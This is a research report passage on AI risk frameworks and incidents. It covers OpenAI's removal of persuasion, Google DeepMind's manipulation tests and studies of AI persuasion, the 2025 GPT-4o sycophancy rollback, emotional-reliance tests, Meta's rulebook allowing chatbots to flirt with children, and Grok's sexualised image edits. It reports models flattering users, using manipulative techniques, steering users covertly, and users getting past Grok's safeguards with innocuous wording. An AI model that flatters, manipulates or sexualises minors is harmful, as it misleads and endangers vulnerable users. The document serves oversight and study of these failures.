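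The last criterion requires harm that people feel at once or cannot feasibly remedy. Persuasion may not meet it, because opinions usually change slowly and opponents can argue back. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, considers this the only criterion that technically excludes persuasion. He objects that a sufficiently persuasive model could also talk people out of undoing the harm, or convince them that it isn't very persuasive. Election results are hard to reverse even without such a model, because voters who regret their choice usually have to wait years for another vote.

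Persuasion therefore most clearly fails the severity criterion, and arguably fails the criteria for measurement and reversibility. But these failures don't fully explain why OpenAI removed it. In the same revision, the company created Research Categories for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but need better threat models or tests. If the only problem with persuasion was that it was hard to measure, it belonged in this group, which includes nuclear weapons. Leaving it out makes sense only if OpenAI had concluded that persuasion could not contribute to severe harm as the framework defines it, and the revised framework contains no argument for that conclusion.

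OpenAI kept parts of the old persuasion category under other names. Its research category for long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering attacks, and the one for undermining safeguards includes deception. OpenAI continued to study whether a model could deceive its overseers or trick someone during a cyberattack, but no longer tracked whether a model could change the minds of a large part of the public.

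### Rules and investigations in place of a threshold

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns persuasion to three other kinds of protection, none of which sets a level of persuasive ability that would delay a launch.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. Before release, staff can train a model to follow the rules and check whether it refuses forbidden requests. But these checks don't measure how persuasive the model would be if someone got past its refusals. For the categories it still tracks, OpenAI tests versions of a model that rarely refuse, to find out what an attacker could obtain.

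OpenAI also restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. The restriction applies from the first day and gives the company a reason to close accounts that violate it. But it works only if customers comply or OpenAI catches those who don't, and it stays the same even if the next model is more persuasive.

Investigations of misuse can uncover influence operations, including methods no tester had imagined. They require a model that people are already using, so before a launch they can only provide lessons from earlier models. OpenAI added that many persuasion risks need solutions from society, and mentioned its support for technical standards and state laws on labelling AI-generated content. Labels can help people recognise a fake video, but they don't show what is wrong with an argument.

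In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to OpenAI's decision. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, said it ignored people for whom persuasion could be especially dangerous, including children and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were giving risks lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on those risks.

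An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, defended the change. He considered malicious persuasion less clearly defined than weapons or hacking and hard to evaluate before release, and he thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with it. OpenAI's Sandhini Agarwal told Axios that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

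Agarwal's argument has merit. A framework that covered every harm would give none of them much attention, and most political spam isn't a catastrophe. Bogen's criticism fits the dates, but a Medium rating doesn't show that OpenAI's models were close to High, because the gap between those levels is very large. Losing the published rating mattered more, because with it outsiders could have seen whether the models were approaching High, and OpenAI would have had to explain itself if they were.

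### A listed risk with no tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI again listed manipulation as a risk, this time in its Frontier Governance Framework, because the EU Code of Practice does. It said its Preparedness Framework, which still omits persuasion, remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the document's other three risks, but says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation. In place of a table of tiers, the document has a short paragraph that calls OpenAI's approach "exploratory" and refers to "this risk tier" without defining one.

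OpenAI's release process starts with preset test scores that indicate whether a model may have reached a new tier. Manipulation has no tier, so it has no such score. OpenAI could still find the risk unacceptable under its general rule, but it hasn't described any result that would require it to.

Without tiers for manipulation, OpenAI's document also seems to fall short of the Code's requirement of measurable tiers for every risk. The document is only a public summary of the safety framework OpenAI maintains for the EU, so the full version might contain these tiers, although the word "exploratory" makes that unlikely. OpenAI has promised to review the document at least once a year and to publish material changes within 30 days, so the public should learn fairly quickly if it adds them.

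OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better response to manipulation than testing before it. This is partly right, because an influence operation needs accounts, an audience and usually money, and testing the model reveals nothing about them. But monitoring helps only after an operation has begun. It is also aimed at misuse by customers, whereas some people mainly fear that an AI company will secretly instruct its own chatbot what to promote.

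### Google DeepMind's critical level

Google DeepMind's critical level for manipulation, introduced in September 2025, applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts. The change must happen over the course of people's interactions with the model, and additional harm on a severe scale must reasonably be expected. Google DeepMind also calls its level exploratory, but unlike OpenAI, it has a release rule, which is the same safety-case review it uses at its other critical levels.

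In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower tier of tracked levels for CBRN weapons, automated research and misalignment. The tier doesn't cover manipulation, although the company says it may add more risks. A model that could do significant but not severe harm by manipulating people would therefore not reach any level.

Google DeepMind recommends against very costly security for models at this level because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI's last criterion rests on much the same reasoning. Google DeepMind used this reasoning to decide how strong the protections should be, but kept the threshold and the tests.

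Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two tests. In the first, 610 people in the UK gave their opinion on a topic before and after receiving information about it. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot that Google had instructed to persuade them and supplied with manipulative techniques. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments. Google also checked whether people would sign a petition or donate to a related cause. The second test automatically counted how often the model used manipulative techniques, both in those conversations and in simulated ones where another chatbot played the user.

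On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, influenced people more than the flashcards did. Google found no significant difference between the two models, and the results were not close to its alert threshold, the preset point at which staff look more closely. It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level. However, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, even when its only instruction was to help the user reach a decision. Google did not find that this made the model more effective and said it would keep monitoring it.

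This is a real test before release, but outsiders can't tell how far the result fell below the alert threshold, because Google doesn't state what result would have reached it. The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a study of this size could miss a modest improvement, and several such improvements in a row could add up to a large one.

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, later extended the method to nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. In one version, the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro to manipulate people. In another, it had a hidden goal but no instruction to use manipulative techniques, and was told not to deceive anyone. Results differed by topic and country. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the model was least effective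 on health, where the researchers tried to influence which dietary supplements people preferred.

The studies also showed why manipulation is expensive to test. Akbulut and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how many manipulative techniques a model used and how many minds it changed, so developers can't replace human participants with an automated count of the techniques. The researchers also couldn't ethically cause serious harm, so they used small stakes as a stand-in for large ones. Because people's opinions can change for good reasons as well as bad, they call their measure of success "persuasive" instead of "manipulative".

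### Measuring persuasion before release

Two large studies from 2026 help test the claim that developers can't usefully measure this risk in advance. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

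| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

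The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it could supply. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. This makes persuasion harder to distinguish from manipulation, because a model can mislead people just by making many factual claims, some of them false.

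In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. However, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That supports the view that most of the harm is reversible, though someone who votes or donates the next day doesn't get the chance to reconsider.

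A developer could run an experiment like this before a launch. It is also close to what OpenAI's 2023 scale required, which was a comparison of models with human persuaders. In text conversations, these AI systems were clearly more persuasive than the random person in the definition of Medium. Whether they had reached High depends on what "country-wide change agent" means. Such a person probably needs fame and an audience as well as good arguments, and the experiment didn't measure fame or audience.

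The second study, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), examined reach. The researchers built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it in their daily lives for eight weeks. For some voters, the chatbot secretly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

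Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, secret persuasion produced a change of about 1 percentage point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation produced a change of about 21 points. The researchers chose a subject they expected to come up often, but after five weeks only a third of the people in the secret group had seen it mentioned. The researchers therefore added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot, but 40% of the group still never saw the subject mentioned.

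Lack of exposure explains only part of the result. Being in the secret group raised the chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had been persuaded as much as people in the open conversation were, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.36). The actual effect was less than a fifth of that. A passing mention in a chat about something else is evidently much less persuasive than a sustained argument. People in the secret group were also slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it.

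This is good evidence that a laboratory score can greatly overstate what a chatbot does in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues recommend that evaluations also measure how often persuasive content reaches people. They acknowledge that a determined company could do more than they did, for example by training a model to be persuasive instead of only changing its instructions. They also suggest that outsiders could detect secret steering, even by the company that runs the chatbot, by regularly asking chatbots the same questions and checking whether the answers change.

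The result supports OpenAI's case less than it first appears to, because OpenAI describes harmful manipulation mainly in terms of influence operations, election interference and coordinated campaigns. The people running these can send the first message and argue openly, as the AI did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, instead of waiting for a chatbot user to mention politics. Many recipients would ignore the message, whereas the participants in the experiments had agreed to talk. But for those who reply, the laboratory figure is more relevant, and a developer can obtain it before release.

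Developers can also roughly estimate reach in advance from records of their existing products. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. OpenAI is right that only monitoring can show who is using a model to persuade whom, but that is a reason to monitor use as well as estimate reach in advance.

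OpenAI could write a tier on this basis without settling every question about democracy. For example, a model could qualify if, when instructed to persuade, it beats professional canvassers in text conversations by at least five points. Before releasing such a model, the company would have to show that the model resists requests to run covert political campaigns and that monitoring can detect one customer holding thousands of similar conversations. The AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues compared with canvassers would, on average, already have met the five-point threshold.

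## Sycophancy and emotional reliance in ChatGPT

In April 2025, the same month it dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. It withdrew the update within days. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, whether or not it is true or good for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, the update also made ChatGPT validate doubts, fuel anger and urge people to act on impulse.

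Emotional reliance is a related harm that usually takes longer to develop. OpenAI uses the term for signs that someone has become exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Sycophancy can encourage this, because people can easily come to prefer a model that always agrees with them to friends who don't. But a lonely person could still become dependent on an honest model, so developers need separate tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance.

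### Known in advance

Researchers had listed related harms years earlier. Weidinger and colleagues warned in their 2021 taxonomy that people who think of a system as human may rely on it too much or use it unsafely. NIST's 2024 profile includes "emotional entanglement" with AI systems in its category for human-AI interaction. Both entries are broad, so a developer would still have had to decide which chatbot answers should count as failures.

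OpenAI had also seen the problem in its own business in 2020, when its language model powered Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got detailed, disturbing guidance. Staff argued about whether Replika should keep its access, and the two companies eventually stopped working together. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". This account comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

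On 21 March 2025, five weeks before the update, OpenAI published *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*, which covers two studies by its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study in which 981 people used it daily. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since people who are already unhappy may turn to a chatbot more often.

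The safety researchers thought ChatGPT could prompt people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough, and that the company didn't adopt the idea until months later.

Sycophancy was easier to test for than reliance, because it can show up in a single answer. Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company's release process did not include a test for it.

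### How the update passed review

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, OpenAI trains the model to produce answers that score well on a weighted set of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

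OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others had each looked beneficial but together had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The updated model then went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What staff examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
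| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Spot checks | How the model came across to experienced staff who talked with it | Some felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly help for malicious users, plus answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Small user trial (A/B test) | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |

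Only the safety evaluations could clearly block a release, and they mostly tested how the model responded to people with bad intentions. They covered requests for help with a crime, but usually not cases where the model flattered a well-meaning person into a bad decision. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and deception, but mostly to track progress over time. It was researching emotional reliance but hadn't yet built that work into the release process.

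The user trial was a poor check on sycophancy because it relied on user ratings, and staff had trained the model partly on such ratings. If people tend to reward flattery, both steps favour a flattering model, so a good trial result added less independent evidence than it seemed to.

The spot checks, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", were the only unfavourable signal. Some experienced staff had a bad feeling about the update, but its test results were good and OpenAI decided to release it. The company later called this decision "the wrong call".

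Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said this version felt off and was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

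Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection, but they suggest different remedies. OpenAI mainly needed a better test if the testers hadn't identified the problem. If they had identified it but lost the argument because of usage figures, the company also needed to give them more power over the decision. The employees' version is more specific, and OpenAI's later promises address both problems.

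### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. In one example from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a user jokingly pitched a cafe serving soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. That night, to reduce the worst of the behaviour, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

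Monitoring after release caught the flattery quickly because it was obvious and people found it funny or annoying enough to post about. Emotional reliance is much less likely to produce complaints, since the people affected may be the most satisfied users. OpenAI wasn't looking for reliance in users' conversations either. At the time, its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or distress.

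The rollback also solved only part of the problem. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. GPT-4o remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The count doesn't establish how many would have had a crisis anyway, or how many cases a better review in April would have prevented. Still, such cases are why a company might want to know how its model responds to someone in crisis before it releases an update to 500 million weekly users.

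### Behaviour as a reason to block a launch

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. It said it would block releases based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its review, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

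The rule directly addressed what had gone wrong in April. If OpenAI had followed it then, the testers' unease could have been enough to stop the update. But the company didn't say how serious an objection had to be, or who would decide when testers' judgments conflicted with usage figures. The Preparedness Framework is clearer about who decides, since it names the committee that gives advice and the executives who can reject it.

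Almost six months later, on 27 October, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. The standard tests already covered suicide and self-harm. In November, OpenAI confirmed in the GPT-5.1 system card that the additions were part of its safety review before deployment.

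### What the new tests measure

More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, for instance by writing ideal answers and rating responses. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what the model should and shouldn't do in each kind of conversation. In its example of a good response on emotional reliance, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model thanks them, explains that it can add to what people offer but not replace it, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier.

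The tests are narrower than their names suggest. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the emotional reliance test checks whether the model's answers break the company's policies on unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. The mental health test does the same for conversations where the user shows signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. Another language model grades the answers, and the score is the share that don't break the policy.

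OpenAI also estimated how many people have such conversations, and compared its October update of GPT-5 with older models:

| Subject | Weekly users showing possible signs | Automated score, August to October GPT-5 | Undesired answers found by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% to 92% | 39% fewer |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 77% to 91% | 52% fewer |
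| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 50% to 97% | 42% fewer |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million, with some people in more than one group. OpenAI warns that the estimates could change materially, because when a condition is rare, even an accurate detector flags many people who don't have it. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company might be understating the risk, since 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. Far fewer people show signs of a crisis in any one week.

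The automated scores improved far more than the clinicians' ratings. On the automated mental health test, the share of failing answers fell by nearly 90%, from 73% for the earlier GPT-5 to 8% for the October model. The clinicians found only 39% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 was already more than 25% better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies at launch, so the October model should have improved more on GPT-4o than on the earlier GPT-5.

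Much of the gap probably comes from how OpenAI chose the questions. It built the automated tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August model was bound to score low. The clinicians also rated a different set of conversations. The automated grader may also be more lenient than a clinician. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how often the two agree, but neither of its October documents gives that figure.

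The clinicians reached the same conclusion about an answer only 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 97% therefore shows that the model follows OpenAI's written policy closely, but it is weaker evidence that the model's answers are clinically right. OpenAI also uses the same guides to train the model and to track its performance, so a high score partly reflects how well the model has learned them.

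OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. In October it reported more than 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations. That month, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, praised GPT-5's advice but said it couldn't pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had made "meaningful improvements" to its safeguards in long conversations.

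### Scores without a pass mark

By 2026 OpenAI was testing long conversations with simulated users, language models that play a person in difficulty and react to each answer. The grader checks every reply the model gives, instead of only the last one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, compares two new models with the one they replaced:

| Replies that followed policy | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
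|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

On the self-harm test, the share of Sol's replies that broke the policy tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression but released the model, explaining that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses on any of the three subjects. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

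As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to a favourable result from real use than to an unfavourable one from before release. It had better grounds this time because it counted bad responses rather than asking whether users enjoyed them, and it disclosed the regression on the day of the launch. The simulated users are also deliberately adversarial, so real people may not push the model nearly as hard.

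Still, online experiments detect rare failures poorly unless they are very large. If 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI estimated in 2025, a trial with 100,000 people would include only about 150 of them. OpenAI doesn't give the size of its experiments in its explanation, so an outsider can't tell whether the company had good evidence that the problem was absent or too little data to see it.

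The safety sections of the August card contain no pass mark for any of these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, says the company's tests are meant to ensure that a model's behaviour "meets our safety bar", but gives no number for the bar. In July, OpenAI had published results for a new voice model, GPT-Live-1, which scored 84% on spoken mental health prompts and 91% on emotional reliance, compared with 57% and 72% for the older voice mode. If OpenAI has a fixed minimum for the spoken mental health test, it can't be higher than 84%.

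OpenAI has some good reasons not to publish a fixed pass mark. It makes the tests hard on purpose and keeps changing them, so a score of 90% this year may mean something different next year. A pass mark could also tempt staff to keep the questions easy. A rule about regressions would avoid both problems. For example, OpenAI could commit to delaying any model that does significantly worse on self-harm tests than the one it replaces, unless a named executive accepts the result and the company publishes the evidence, including the size of any user trial. In August, OpenAI voluntarily published part of such a justification.

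OpenAI reports no delayed launch in the October 2025 addendum or the safety sections of the August card. The tests may still have held back a model, because if an early version fails and staff retrain it, the public sees only the version that passed. But the August release is the clearest public test of the 2025 promise so far, and it shows that a significant decline on one of these measures is not enough by itself to stop a launch.

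Sycophancy has become harder to track. OpenAI said in 2025 that GPT-5 had reduced it, but the August 2026 card has no section on it, although it has one on hallucinations. OpenAI may well test for it internally, but outsiders can't use that card to check whether the behaviour that led to the new rules has returned.

### Reliance builds up over time

All of these tests assess the model's replies, but the MIT study's warning was about how much people used ChatGPT. A person can become dependent on a chatbot even if every reply is acceptable. The same MIT lab later found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated mental health crises but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

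OpenAI's business goals make this harder to judge. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hannah Wong, OpenAI's spokesperson, said the company pays attention to whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

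That is true of most people who return, but the figure also rises when people can't stop using ChatGPT. To tell the two groups apart, OpenAI would have to follow heavy users over several months and ask about their sleep, friendships and work, as well as how much they like the product. It could do this with volunteers after a release and use the results to judge the next model.

OpenAI has at least widened its tests beyond emergencies. Its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes an open benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that includes everyday stress and difficult relationships. OpenAI included the benchmark in its October system cards, among them *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Everyday problems like these are closer to the conversations in which reliance probably begins, but a benchmark can't measure what happens to the person afterwards.

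Outsiders can now compare OpenAI with other developers on crisis conversations. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for mental health support, which made the simulations more realistic. Newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled when suicide came up in creative writing or roleplay. In those cases a developer also has to decide how much freedom to give an adult who says the conversation is fiction.

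## Sexual content and children: Meta's internal rules and xAI's Grok

Sexual content involving children appears in nearly every published taxonomy, and no developer defends it. It should be easier to turn into a rule and a test than emotional reliance, but two companies failed to do so in 2025. Staff at Meta approved written rules that let chatbots flirt with children. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave users of the social network X an image editor, and many used it to make sexualised pictures of real people, including children.

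Risks involving sexual content and children fall under the usage-policy track, where developers publish almost no launch conditions. Release decisions therefore depend largely on internal rules that outsiders rarely see.

### A rulebook made of examples

In August 2025 Reuters reviewed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to its report, which Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the document ran to more than 200 pages and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when building and training the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document.

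A broad rule such as "don't sexualise children" gives little help to a contractor who has to decide whether a chatbot's compliment to a child is acceptable. The standards therefore gave sample prompts and replies, and labelled each one acceptable or unacceptable.

Meta says its policies prohibit content that sexualises children and sexualised roleplay between adults and minors. But its internal standards allowed a chatbot to hold a romantic or sensual conversation with a child. They prohibited describing sexual actions to the child during roleplay, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, a newsletter item on both companies' new rules for teenagers. They also allowed a chatbot to praise a child's physical attractiveness, and one of the approved replies was to an eight-year-old. The standards did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but that rule did not cover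 older children.

The permission to flirt with children probably came from the way the rulebook was written. To show where a ban begins, the writer of a rulebook puts a forbidden reply next to a milder one, and both need labels. If the only labels are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", a reply that no sensible person would want can be labelled acceptable because it is less bad than the forbidden one. Meta's staff seem to have known about this problem, since the document warned that its examples weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". But a contractor would still have marked the milder reply as acceptable, and a model trained on such marks would have learned that flirting with a child was allowed.

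The same thing happened with other categories. The standards banned hate speech but allowed statements that demean people because of a protected characteristic, and one approved example was a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Chatbots could also invent damaging falsehoods about a living person if they added a disclaimer. But they had to refuse requests for nude pictures of celebrities outright, and a disclaimer made no difference. Meta's staff could evidently write a firm rule, so using examples didn't make the weak rules on children unavoidable.

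Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Other passages that Reuters had raised were still in place, and the company declined to share the revised version.

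Meta's description of the examples as "erroneous" is hard to reconcile with their approval by three departments and the chief ethicist. The reviewers may have approved a very long document without comparing each example with the policy it was supposed to apply, which would call for better checking. Or they may have read the examples and accepted them, which would call for different people in charge. Meta hasn't said which happened.

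At the end of August 2025, about two weeks after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was changing its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). Outsiders can test that change by talking to the chatbots, but they would need to see the rulebook to check whether its new examples are better than the old ones. In his September *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots* (2025), Senator Edward Markey asked for a copy of the standards and told the company to stop giving minors access to its chatbots until it could show that they were safe.

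### Automating the reviewers

Three months before the Reuters report, the American broadcaster NPR obtained internal documents about how Meta reviews new features. Until then, human evaluators had done almost all of Meta's privacy and integrity reviews, which include checking whether a feature could harm minors. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) reports that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

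Risk assessors used to have to approve an update before a product team could release it to billions of users. Under the new system, the team fills in a questionnaire and gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. People still review some projects by hand, including some that involve new risks, but no longer by default. Product teams decide whether to ask for a manual review, according to the same report, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* from The Public's Radio.

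Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". TipRanks' *Meta plans to automate many of product risk assessments, NPR reports* says the documents included youth risk and AI safety among the areas for automation. Both can be true, because many questions about young users are routine. But someone has to recognise the unusual ones, and Meta gave much of that job to product teams, who are also trying to launch the product. Meta made an exception for the European Union because the legal requirements there are stricter, as heise online's *Internal documents* notes, so it could evidently keep human reviewers where the law gave it a reason to.

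People approved the content standards, so automation didn't cause that failure, but it could make a similar one harder to notice. If a rule allows flirting with children, a human reviewer may object to it, while an automated system that checks products against the company's rules is more likely to apply it.

### What xAI wrote down

xAI updated its *Risk Management Framework* (xAI, 2025) in the same month as the Reuters report. It covers two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. Under malicious use, it focuses on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

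The framework sets two numerical conditions for deployment. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It must also give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The framework has no entry for sexual content, minors or altered pictures of real people.

Two passages from xAI come close to addressing sexual content involving children. xAI trains its public models to decline requests that show clear intent to commit a crime that risks severe harm to others, which ought to include making child sexual abuse material. But the company sets no test or pass mark for this "basic refusal policy". It also presents Grok's public presence on X as a way to find problems, since staff can watch how people use the chatbot and respond quickly.

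xAI's framework for deciding on launches didn't mention sexualised images, but its acceptable use policy forbade those of minors. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the most detailed official account of the episode, records the companies' position that sexualised deepfakes of identifiable adults, meaning AI-made or AI-altered images that appear to show them, also violated their policies.

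### The "Edit Image" button

Grok could alter photographs long before the scandal. The Canadian commissioner describes three changes that made this progressively easier:

- **About April 2025:** users could ask the @Grok account, which replies publicly in conversations on X, to edit an image.
- **July 2025:** a new model, Grok Imagine, became better at preserving a person's facial likeness.
- **23–24 December 2025:** an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures across X, including pictures that other people had posted. It took users to Grok's own website, where they could edit the picture and then download it or post it on X.

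The December change made an existing ability available next to almost every photograph on X. David Thiel, a former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Washington Post that merging the tools into X let sexual images spread at unprecedented speed and scale.

According to X and xAI, "adversarial users" then got round the safeguards by describing what they wanted in innocuous words. The companies say they learned of the problem and began investigating on 28 December. An apology soon appeared on Grok's account, and many people mistook it for a statement by the company. A user had asked the chatbot to write it, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026), which had found no official acknowledgement from xAI or Musk by 2 January.

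### Counting the images

Estimates of the scale come from the press and two non-profit groups, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and AI Forensics. X gave the Canadian commissioner one much smaller figure.

| Origin | Figure | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
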